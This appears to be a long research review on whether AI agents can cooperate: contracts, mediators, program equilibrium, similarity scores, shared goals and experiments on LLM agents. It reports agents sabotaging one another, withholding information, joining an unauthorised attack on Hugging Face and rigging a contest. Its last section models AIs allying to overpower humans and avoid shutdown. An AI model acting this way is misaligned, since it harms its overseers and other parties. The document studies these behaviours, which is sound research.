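| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these devices except the simpler form of reputation can support cooperation among self-interested players in a demanding kind of equilibrium. They prove a weaker version of the result for the simpler form. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from how well the models used each device. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easy to use because they state the changed incentives, whereas a model has to interpret a record and predict behavior from it. He also cautions that a different implementation of reputation might do better.

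The models used their partners' records oddly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. A cheater would therefore have lost nothing by changing its name, if it could.

Contracts raised the total payoff, but it was not always split evenly among the models. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, which is more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice in these games.

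The last column shows what happens over 1,000 steps if models that earn more become more common. Without a device, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, selection leads to almost complete cooperation. But in Lee's market, copying the highest earner destroyed the agreement, because an outsider could profit from the price that members kept up. In *CoopEval*, a player that turns down a well-designed mediator faces defection, so it has much less to gain from staying out.

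This is good evidence that selection need not favour cheating. It is much weaker evidence about outsiders, because nobody enters a game midway and none of the six models was built to exploit the others. Players can also ignore any of the devices, so it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

### Devices that exist only in the prompt

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tried similar devices in stories about AI risks. They wrote 1,535 scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, each with the structure of one of six simple games. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time overall and 47 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas.

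Cobben and colleagues then added text to the prompt telling six models that a device, such as a mediator or a binding contract, was in place. Without this text, the models averaged 62 per cent. The mediator raised that average by 31 percentage points and the contract by only 3, whereas in *CoopEval* the contract had the larger effect.

These words have different meanings in the two studies. The mediator in *GT-HarmBench* privately recommends an action to each player and does not act for anyone. This can help two players who only need to pick the same option. But in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting still gives a player a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends, so a model that cooperates is following advice against its own interest. An agent under competitive pressure might stop following that advice.

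The contract did badly partly because of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Models told that the other driver had agreed to swerve often drove straight. Both players got the same kind of message, so crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent of games. Telling an agent what the other side has agreed to do can make things worse if the agreement does not bind that agent too.

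### Reading the other agent's program

Unlike a person, a computer program might be able to prove what it will do in the future, if its rival can read its code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this as a game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it acts.

Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 2 points each in the small dilemma. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. This works in a single encounter, without a court or a later round to punish defectors. A program can easily recognise a copy of itself. *Program equilibrium* describes a BASIC program, written by Howard in 1988, that printed "Same Program"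 when given its own text.

Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so the original defects. If two companies wrote their agents separately, the agents would never cooperate this way, however similar the companies' intentions.

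*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. The program, called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the logic is sound, FairBot can't prove that a program will cooperate when it will actually defect, so no program can exploit it.

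Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why using Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If the statement has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The formal system can establish this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. An added comment in the code no longer matters, because the proof is about what the program does.

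No real program can search for proofs forever, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the argument to programs with limited resources. Oesterheld (2018) avoids proofs in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program cooperates with a small probability. Otherwise, it runs the other program to find out what that program does against it, and does the same. If two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on until one cooperates without running its opponent. Each earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate.

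If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain has about 20 levels on average. An opponent that always defects earns 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 points, well below the 2 it would get by submitting the same program. Oesterheld likens the method to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

All these programs protect themselves against an opponent that hides its code by defecting against it. This protects them less in a market, because customers will buy from a cheap seller whether or not its rivals can read its program. If the agreement's members respond by dropping their own restraint, the agreement has ended anyway.

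### Similarity instead of source code

A language model would learn little about another by reading its code, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Nobody can yet use those weights to prove what a model will do in a negotiation. Two agents that use the same model may also have different prompts. A rougher method is to test how alike two agents are and tell them the result.

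In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in the small prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar it was to the other player. Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose both players intend to keep their points, which is worth 1 to each. If one switches to giving and the other also switches with probability *b*, the first expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 when *b* is above one half.

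Six of the nine models behaved roughly like this, but more cautiously. They always defected at 0 per cent, always cooperated at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 and never at 100, which is hard to explain as the result of any calculation. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

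Philosophers disagree about whether such cooperation is rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and giving up a point doesn't cause the other player to do the same. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also treats its choice as evidence, and that choice is good evidence about what its near-copy will do.

However, the models were much too easy to convince. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100. A cheater could therefore do well by presenting a meaningless score.

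Scores from real tests had mixed effects. Agreement on questions about morality or personality led to payoffs of about 1.7, slightly above the mediator's in *CoopEval*. Agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was so low that payoffs barely rose above 1. But payoffs rose to 1.62 when the models judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, because they rated themselves as more alike than their agreement scores indicated.

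Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which is discouraging for markets. And a high score among the members of an agreement gives an outsider no reason to join.

### Merging

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) likened two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that could trade or merge. Dai pointed out that companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what the other side hides. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the company serve its owners. AIs might avoid that last problem by building a third AI to pursue a goal they have agreed on.

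Dai returned to the idea in 2019. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* proposes that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, the formulas that score how good each outcome is. If two AIs have utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the merged AI could maximise *w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂, where *w* is the weight the two agree on.

Suppose two evenly matched AIs want the same 100 units of computing power, each for its own project, and fighting over it would waste 40. Each can expect 30 from the fight. If they instead built a successor that valued both projects equally, it could put 50 into each. They could build it where both can inspect the work, then transfer their resources to it a little at a time so that neither risks much at any step, and finally shut down so that neither can break the agreement later.

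Merging would remove the problem of keeping an agreement, but the agents would still have to agree on *w*, and each would gain by exaggerating how well it would do in a fight. The successor also might not do what they intended.

Current AI systems seem unable to merge in Dai's full sense. A language model has no explicit utility function to merge, and as with programs that read each other, neither side could easily verify what the other had built. But two companies could merge their agents in a cruder way by replacing them with one, writing its instructions together and having a host they both trust confirm which model and prompt it runs. The shared agent would work much like a mediator, and it would be reliable only to the extent that it obeyed its instructions. Both companies would also have to agree to this, and a company that wants to be able to change or shut down its own agent may refuse.

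A merger stops its members from cheating each other, but it does no more about outsiders than a binding contract would. If three of Lee's four sellers merged or signed such a contract, the fourth would still earn more than any of them.

### Making it costly to stay out

Economists and diplomats have designed measures aimed at those who don't join an agreement. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from countries that stay out. In his model, without such penalties, only agreements with minimal emissions cuts were stable, but small trade penalties could sustain a large group of countries making substantial cuts.

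The penalty can be small because it only has to exceed what an outsider gains by staying out, which is often much less than the damage the outsider does. In Lee's market with eight sellers, that gain is 0.007 a round, so a penalty of 0.01 on a lone outsider would make joining the better choice.

Members of an agreement need some way to penalize agents that stay out of it. Agents that buy services from one another could charge non-members more or refuse to deal with them. Claude Opus 5 had this kind of power over its rivals when it sold them goods wholesale. But sellers whose only customers are the public have nothing to withhold from their rivals, and members that boycott a non-member also lose its business.

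Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only once enough parties have joined. If Lee's eight sellers require all eight to sign, a seller that refuses can no longer benefit from the high price as an outsider. It earns 0.117 with the agreement and 0.035 without it, so it signs. The clause works only if the others would abandon the agreement when one seller refuses. If one does refuse, the remaining seven could earn 0.064 each by going ahead without it, so they may well waive the clause. Requiring all eight also gives every seller a veto, and it does nothing about a seller that arrives after the agreement has started.

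The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined the two approaches. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty and took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Whoever controls something that every competitor needs can also hold later arrivals to the agreement. The owner of the lobby where the vending machines stand could admit only machines that pay refunds, and unplug any that stopped. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a marketplace, a payment network or a supplier of computing power. Whoever controls it doesn't need an outsider's consent, and the outsider can't profit from staying out because it would have no customers.

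But the gateway may have competitors. If a second marketplace admits sellers on looser terms and customers follow those sellers, the marketplaces can start a race to the bottom, much as American states did over company charters. The owner's motives also matter, because an owner who can exclude a seller for cheating on refunds could also exclude one just for charging less than $3.00 for a can.

| Device | Against cheaters | Against outsiders |
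|---|---|---|
| Contract with penalties | Strong, if someone can observe and punish a breach | Members can pay outsiders to sign, but others may then hold out for payment |
| Mediator that acts for its members | Strong, because members hand over the decision | Can adjust the members' response, but can't make anyone join |
| Reputation | Weak in *CoopEval*; fails if cheaters can change names | Works only if customers care about the standard |
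| Reading programs | Strong in theory; not practical for language models | Members can refuse to cooperate, but the outsider can still sell |
| Similarity score | Uncertain, because models trust meaningless scores | None |
| Merging | Complete, if the successor works as intended | None beyond that of a binding contract |
| Trade penalties | Can also punish members that cheat | Strong, if outsiders need to trade with members |
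| Minimum participation | None after the agreement starts | Encourages joining, if members would really give up; no effect on later entrants |
| Control of an input or platform | Strong, if the owner checks compliance | Strong, unless outsiders can go elsewhere |

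## Whether shared goals make coordination easier

Contracts, mediators and penalties are useful because each party to an agreement could otherwise gain by breaking it. Agents that all wanted the same outcome would gain nothing by cheating, so they might not need them. This is the usual reply to the argument that competing agents cannot stop a race to the bottom. Its strength depends on what the agents share, because "shared goals" can mean at least four things.

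### Four meanings of "shared goals"

Suppose one company owns both vending machines in the lobby, and the agent running each machine wants to maximize the company's total profit. Neither agent cares which machine sells a can. They rank all outcomes the same way, so they fully share a goal.

If the machines belong to rival companies, each agent wants its own machine to do well, but it might also give some weight to its rival's profit.

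Rival agents can also have the same instruction. If both companies tell their agents to maximise profit, each agent still counts only the profit of its own machine. Lee's sellers were in this position, and each could gain by undercutting the others.

Two competing agents may run on the same model. They will probably reason in similar ways, but each pursues the goal its own company gave it, and those goals can conflict.

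Shared goals remove every reason to cheat only if the agents rank all outcomes the same way. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. If both agents want the highest combined payoff, each does best by cooperating whatever the other does, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects.

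Agents that share a goal may not treat their owners equally. If both cared only about the first owner's payoff, they would agree to have the first agent defect and the second cooperate, which pays the first owner 5 and the second 0. The second owner would then have good reason to replace its agent.

Hammond and colleagues point out that people rarely share exactly the same objectives. Two teammates both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. Giving AI agents identical goals is easier, but Hammond and colleagues expect this mostly when a single owner puts several agents to work on one task. The argument that shared goals make coordination easier therefore applies less to agents that compete for customers or votes, because they usually work for different owners.

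### How much agents have to care about each other

Agents with different owners might still avoid a race to the bottom if they gave enough weight to each other's payoffs. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma maximises its own payoff plus *w* times the other's, where *w* is between 0 and 1.

If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better if 5*w* > 1 + *w*, which means *w* must be above 1/4.

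If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 2/3.

Cooperating with a defector takes less concern for the other agent than refusing to cheat a cooperator does. In the first case, an agent gives up 1 point and the other gains 4, while in the second it gives up 2 points to spare the other a loss of 3.

When *w*, the weight each agent gives the other's payoff, is below 1/4, both agents defect, as they would if they did not care about each other. Above 2/3, both cooperate. In between, each prefers to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates, so the game becomes Chicken. At *w* = 1/2, one equilibrium has each agent cooperating two-thirds of the time. Each then gets about 2.6 points on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection and 3 from mutual cooperation.

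Partial concern for a rival does much less to stop a price war over identical goods. If a vending machine agent cuts its price from $3.00 to $2.90, its profit rises from $100 to $190 and its rival's falls from $100 to zero. An agent that gives its rival's profit a weight of *w* relative to its own will hold back only if 100 + 100*w* > 190, or *w* > 0.9. For a cut to $2.99, *w* has to be above 0.99. Such a small cut mostly moves profit from one seller to the other, so only an agent that cares about both almost equally will refuse to make it. Two agents that gave each other's profits half the weight of their own would still undercut each other until the price was close to cost.

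The same half-weight would help a lot in Lee's market, where the products differ. By Lee's formula, the four sellers would settle at a price of about 1.61 and earn 0.146 each, compared with 0.081 when they care only about themselves and 0.201 at the joint-monopoly price. They would get about half of the possible gain without having to enforce an agreement.

### Outsiders who care only about themselves

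These calculations assume that every agent cares about the others. An outsider that cares only about itself can exploit agents with a shared goal. An agent that wants the highest combined payoff, here called a sharer, always cooperates. When a sharer meets an outsider that defects, the sharer gets 0 and the outsider gets 5. Cooperating is still the sharer's best choice by its own standard, because the total would be only 2 if it also defected. But if owners copy whichever agents earn the most, sharers will become rarer.

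How fast they disappear, or whether they do, depends on whom they meet. Suppose a share *x* of all agents are sharers and the rest are outsiders that always defect. Each agent has a portion *r* of its meetings with its own kind and the rest with agents picked at random. A sharer therefore meets another sharer with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*. It earns 3 in those meetings and nothing in the others, so on average it earns

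3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*].

An outsider meets a sharer with probability (1 − *r*)*x* and earns 5. In all its other meetings it earns 1, so on average it earns

1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*.

When sharers are very rare (*x* close to 0), they earn 3*r* and outsiders earn 1, so sharers spread if *r* is above 1/3. When nearly everyone is a sharer (*x* close to 1), sharers earn 3 and outsiders earn 5 − 4*r*, so sharers resist invasion if *r* is above 1/2.

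| Extra chance of meeting one's own kind (*r*) | Earnings when sharers are rare: sharer, outsider | Earnings when sharers are common: sharer, outsider | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 5 | Sharers disappear |
| 0.4 | 1.2, 1 | 3, 3.4 | One-third sharers |
| 0.6 | 1.8, 1 | 3, 2.6 | Sharers take over |

Biologists know a simpler version of this result as Hamilton's rule. *Evolution of Cooperation* derives it for a game in which a cooperating agent gives up *c* and the other gains *b*, and finds that cooperation can persist if *r* is above *c*/*b*. Biologists first applied the rule to relatives, but the derivation requires only that agents tend to meet others of their own type, for whatever reason. That game has a single threshold because a cooperator gives up the same amount whatever the other agent does. Here, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a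 defector, so the two thresholds differ.

*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* defines *r* as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one, which an observer could measure. If sharers did 70 per cent of their deals with other sharers, and outsiders did 20 per cent of theirs with sharers, *r* would be 0.5.

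A shared goal stops the agents that hold it from cheating one another, but it protects them from outsiders only if they deal mostly among themselves. They may be able to do this if they can choose their partners. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, cooperators stay with partners that cooperate and leave those that defect, so defectors looking for a new partner mostly find each other.

If sharers cared only about one another's payoffs, they could also defend themselves by recognising outsiders and defecting against them. Suppose agents meet at random, and sharers always recognise each other but spot an outsider only with probability *k*. An outsider among sharers then earns 5 − 4*k*, which is less than the 3 that sharers earn with each other if *k* is above 1/2. But a lone sharer among outsiders earns only *k*, less than the 1 that outsiders earn with each other. Recognition can therefore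 protect an established group without letting a tiny one grow. If sharers spot nine outsiders in ten, they need to make up about 6 per cent of all agents before they earn more than outsiders.

Shared beliefs can sometimes substitute for shared goals. In the model from *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, people who overestimate how often cooperation pays can do well, as long as they mostly meet others with the same bias. They invest more in things that benefit both parties, even though they care no more about each other than other people do.

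Sellers in an open market have little control over whether their competitors share their goals. An agent that buys supplies from other agents can pick suppliers that share its goal, but an agent running a vending machine cannot choose who runs the machine next to it. If three of Lee's four sellers shared a goal, they would set the same prices as three sellers bound by a contract, and the fourth seller would still earn more than any of them.

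### When agents want the same thing and miss it

Even without outsiders, agents with a shared goal can fail because each knows only part of what matters. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members want the same thing but have different information and make different decisions. No member has a reason to cheat, so the question is which rules the members should follow and how much communication between them is worth.

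Suppose two agents each run one vending machine for the same company. Each morning, each machine has an independent 50% chance of running low, and only its own agent can see whether it is low. A van can restock one machine, which is worth $60 if that machine is low. If both agents call the van, it reaches neither machine and the wasted trip costs $20.

If each agent calls whenever its machine is low, exactly one of them calls on half of all days and both call on a quarter. The company gains 0.5 × $60 − 0.25 × $20 = $25 a day on average. It would gain $30 if only one agent ever called the van, even though the other machine would never get restocked. If the agents could talk, the company would gain $45, because at least one machine is low on three days out of four. Communication is therefore worth up to $15 a day.

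Without communication, the agents also have to know which of them may call. Either choice is worth $30, so they can't work this out from the payoffs. Two drivers have the same problem when both sides of the road are equally safe.

This is also why the models that Hammond and colleagues trained on opposite driving conventions usually failed to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. Hammond and colleagues contrast such cases with two-player zero-sum games, where an agent can choose a strategy that guarantees it a certain result whatever its opponent does. A driver has no such strategy, because safety depends on what the other driver does.

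*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a small game where the players have no conflict of interest. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which it is. Both get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to him without losing points by leaving a light on or off, but they have not agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees them 5 points. Either player can instead end the game and take a point or less.

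If Bob has a chance *p* of reading the light the way Alice meant it, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. This is more than the certain 5 from removing the wall only if *p* is above 3/4. Two strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many of the agents signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that the choice of signal was arbitrary but still used the light to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the light naturally meant a dog. When different models played together, they scored on average well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves.

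Stronger models were not reliably better at this. Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues largely fixed the problem by giving both agents the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers. The agents then consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. The text needs no enforcement in a game like this because no one would gain by rejecting it. A seller outside a price agreement has no such reason to adopt its rules.

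The results are more encouraging when one choice stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players have to match each other's choices without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better by settling on focal points, options that seem obvious to everyone. They failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on a particular culture. Models therefore seem quite good at finding focal points but rather bad at noticing when there isn't one.

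### Copies of the same model

Even two copies of a model do not always agree on what seems natural. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It relied on the light instead, but as Alice it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use the signal to tell them apart. If he guessed, he would be right only half the time. The agents seem to have trusted their copies to understand them, even though they had no consistent signal.

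In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of games. They told 13 models that the other player ran on the same model, but asked each copy to maximise its own reward. The copies played once and could not communicate. A score of 0 meant that their total payoff equalled that of the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and a score of 1 meant that it was the highest possible.

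The two models that ran on their makers' servers both did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best total in four, but scored only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a score of 0.5 would mean a total of 4, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Most of the smaller models, which anyone can download, scored between 0.2 and 0.65 there.

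The smaller models did much better in games that rewarded matching than in games where the players needed to choose differently. When the players needed to choose differently, several models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies picked the same option. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the smaller models in teams of two or three, and most did worse than the equilibrium when each agent had three options.

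For competing sellers, this suggests that copies of one model could match prices more easily than they could divide up customers, at least if they cannot talk. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game did match prices to the penny. Similarity may also do harm when many agents need the same limited resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make a group's results worse when resources are scarce.

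If two agents always choose alike, neither can exploit the other, so a prisoner's dilemma between them can end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Similarity alone does not determine which outcome they reach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran with agents that could communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

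Anthropic attributes the agents' defecting together near the end of the game to conformity among similar agents. But it does not report how many rounds the agents played or whether they knew which would be the last. If they did know, game theory predicts that any selfish players would defect together near the end, so the result is weak evidence that similarity caused the defection.

Agents that cooperate with their copies also risk being fooled by an outsider posing as one, since models sometimes trust meaningless similarity scores.

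### Telling agents to help the group

An owner can tell its agents to work for the group, but they may not act as if they share a goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents running on the same model. Each agent had tasks that required information held by the others. Agents could ask each other for this information, and they lost nothing by sending it because they kept their own copy. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

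By the arithmetic above, an agent that cared even slightly about the others should always have helped, because it lost nothing by helping. The group only had to ask for information, send it and hand in finished tasks. A simple program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Yadav and colleagues then ran two more versions to test whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to do so competently. In one, software made all the requests and the agents only had to reply. In the other, software answered every request and the agents only had to ask for information and hand in their tasks. The table gives results for six of the eight models as a percentage of what the simple program achieved.

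| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when it never had to answer a request and very badly when it did. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it was withholding information. The private reasoning that agents wrote before acting supports this, since agents in the weaker groups often explicitly chose to hold back.

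The evidence that o3-mini agents were unwilling to help is less convincing, because they answered about 95 per cent of requests when the agents made the requests themselves. They also completed three times as many tasks as when software made the requests. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have had trouble with the number of messages.

Yadav and colleagues found that a small bonus for sending information helped the models that withheld it, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of those that struggled with the task. Their results show that a group of agents with the same model, the same instruction and no reason to compete can still do badly. The study tested only 2025 models, so the scores don't show how willing current agents are to help.

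### Groups of agents with one task

Anthropic's experiments with newer models come closer to a real team, because the agents worked for one owner on a common task. In one experiment, 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and the group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

Mythos Preview agents working separately found 21 flaws, compared with 266 for the group that worked together. But the separate agents processed about a quarter as much text, and Anthropic had told them to look only in the core parts of each project. About half of the group's finds came from outside those parts. Within the core parts, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text processed, so the benefit of working together came mostly from being able to choose where to look. The agents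 in the group also specialised, and only 12 of their finds overlapped with those of the separate agents.

The security search was fairly easy to divide among agents, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. Writing one large program together is harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared program.

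Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both groups dealt with few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and finished most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning roles made little difference, and all the resulting games were poor.

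Earlier research found similar problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of seven systems that divide work among several agents. On more than 200 tasks, these systems were often hardly better than a single agent, partly because the agents made conflicting assumptions or failed to pass on information. *CooperBench* (2026) found that letting coding agents communicate did not improve their joint work. The agents left out important information, misjudged what their partners were doing and failed to do what they had promised. An agent can therefore break a promise without gaining anything by it, so a broken agreement is weaker evidence of cheating than it might seem.

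Another of Anthropic's tests resembles the problem that Marschak and Radner studied. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, even though all their members had the same goal of choosing correctly. Agents either withheld their own facts or did not press them once the others seemed to agree.

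Trusting colleagues more would help with this but could make a group easier to deceive. Anthropic also had agents make decisions from reports by four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent. Newer models did better on this test, but outsiders will always have some reason to pose as members of a group that has to trust its members.

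### The same model with conflicting instructions

Agents running on the same model can still come into conflict when their owners want different things. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

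Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. The agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed the harmful programs they had written and asked a person to decide.

That is a large improvement, but in some runs one copy of Mythos 5 first won by force and only later gave the others their access back. Sharing a model cannot by itself explain the high rate of truces, because the copies of Sonnet 4.6 were just as alike, as were those of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suggests that the outcome depends on whether a model considers how others will see the situation and react.

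In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This settled the dispute peacefully, but if the three agents had worked for rival companies, two of those companies might not have wanted their agents to concede.

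All three agents were also present when they made the truce. A fourth agent arriving later with its own instructions could have restarted the conflict, but Anthropic did not test this.

### Helping other agents at a cost

Agents sometimes help each other without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents, each with its own task, joined an unauthorised attack on the software company Hugging Face. The paper analysed the motives of 100 of these agents. Nearly all wanted information that could help with their own tasks, but an automated classifier also detected a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100. Some agents in the wider group knowingly risked failing their own task to get information for the rest.

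In *Help peer*, Goedecke is sceptical of this cooperation. He quotes an agent that reasoned, "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit", but added that helping might free another agent to find something useful to everyone. Goedecke reads this as bargaining by an agent that does not regard other agents' tasks as its own. He argues that competition between agents would end only if there were a single powerful agent or all copies of a model saw themselves as a single agent. He doubts that AI companies are heading towards either, and warns that agents with a common identity could be deceived by an impostor.

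His reading fits the agent he quotes, but it fits less well with the agents that took risks from which they could not benefit. Those agents seem to have cared somewhat about the others. It is hard to tell how much, because many of them already believed that their own task was impossible. An agent in that position loses little by helping, so giving the others even a small weight makes helping them the better choice. Refusing to undercut a rival in the vending machine market would require a weight above 0.9.

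## Whether advanced AI systems would coordinate despite competing

Rivals can form an alliance without caring about each other if each expects to gain more from it than from acting alone. Two vending machine agents have only about $200 a day to share, but much more capable systems might be able to take resources from people, which could make an alliance worthwhile even for bitter rivals. Nobody can test this yet, so both sides of the dispute rely on theory and on analogies with people.

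### Twenty superintelligences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for coordination in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagined 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person), each with a different goal. He thought they would obviously cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. He concluded that plans to keep AIs in check by playing them off against each other would stop working once the AIs were capable enough.

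Suppose two AIs each want control of the same resources, and people can still shut both down. If they act separately, each has a 20 per cent chance of ending up in control, and otherwise people shut both down. If they act together, they have an 80 per cent chance of overpowering people, after which they toss a coin for control. Each then has a 40 per cent chance instead of 20, so both prefer the alliance even though they still want incompatible things.

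The exception is a pair of AIs with exactly opposite goals. Say each gets 1 if it gains control, −1 if its rival does, and 0 if people shut both down. The alliance is then worth 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 to each, and acting separately 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so neither has a reason to join. Goals are unlikely to be this opposed by accident. Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could arrange it on purpose, because they have too little control over the goals an AI ends up with.

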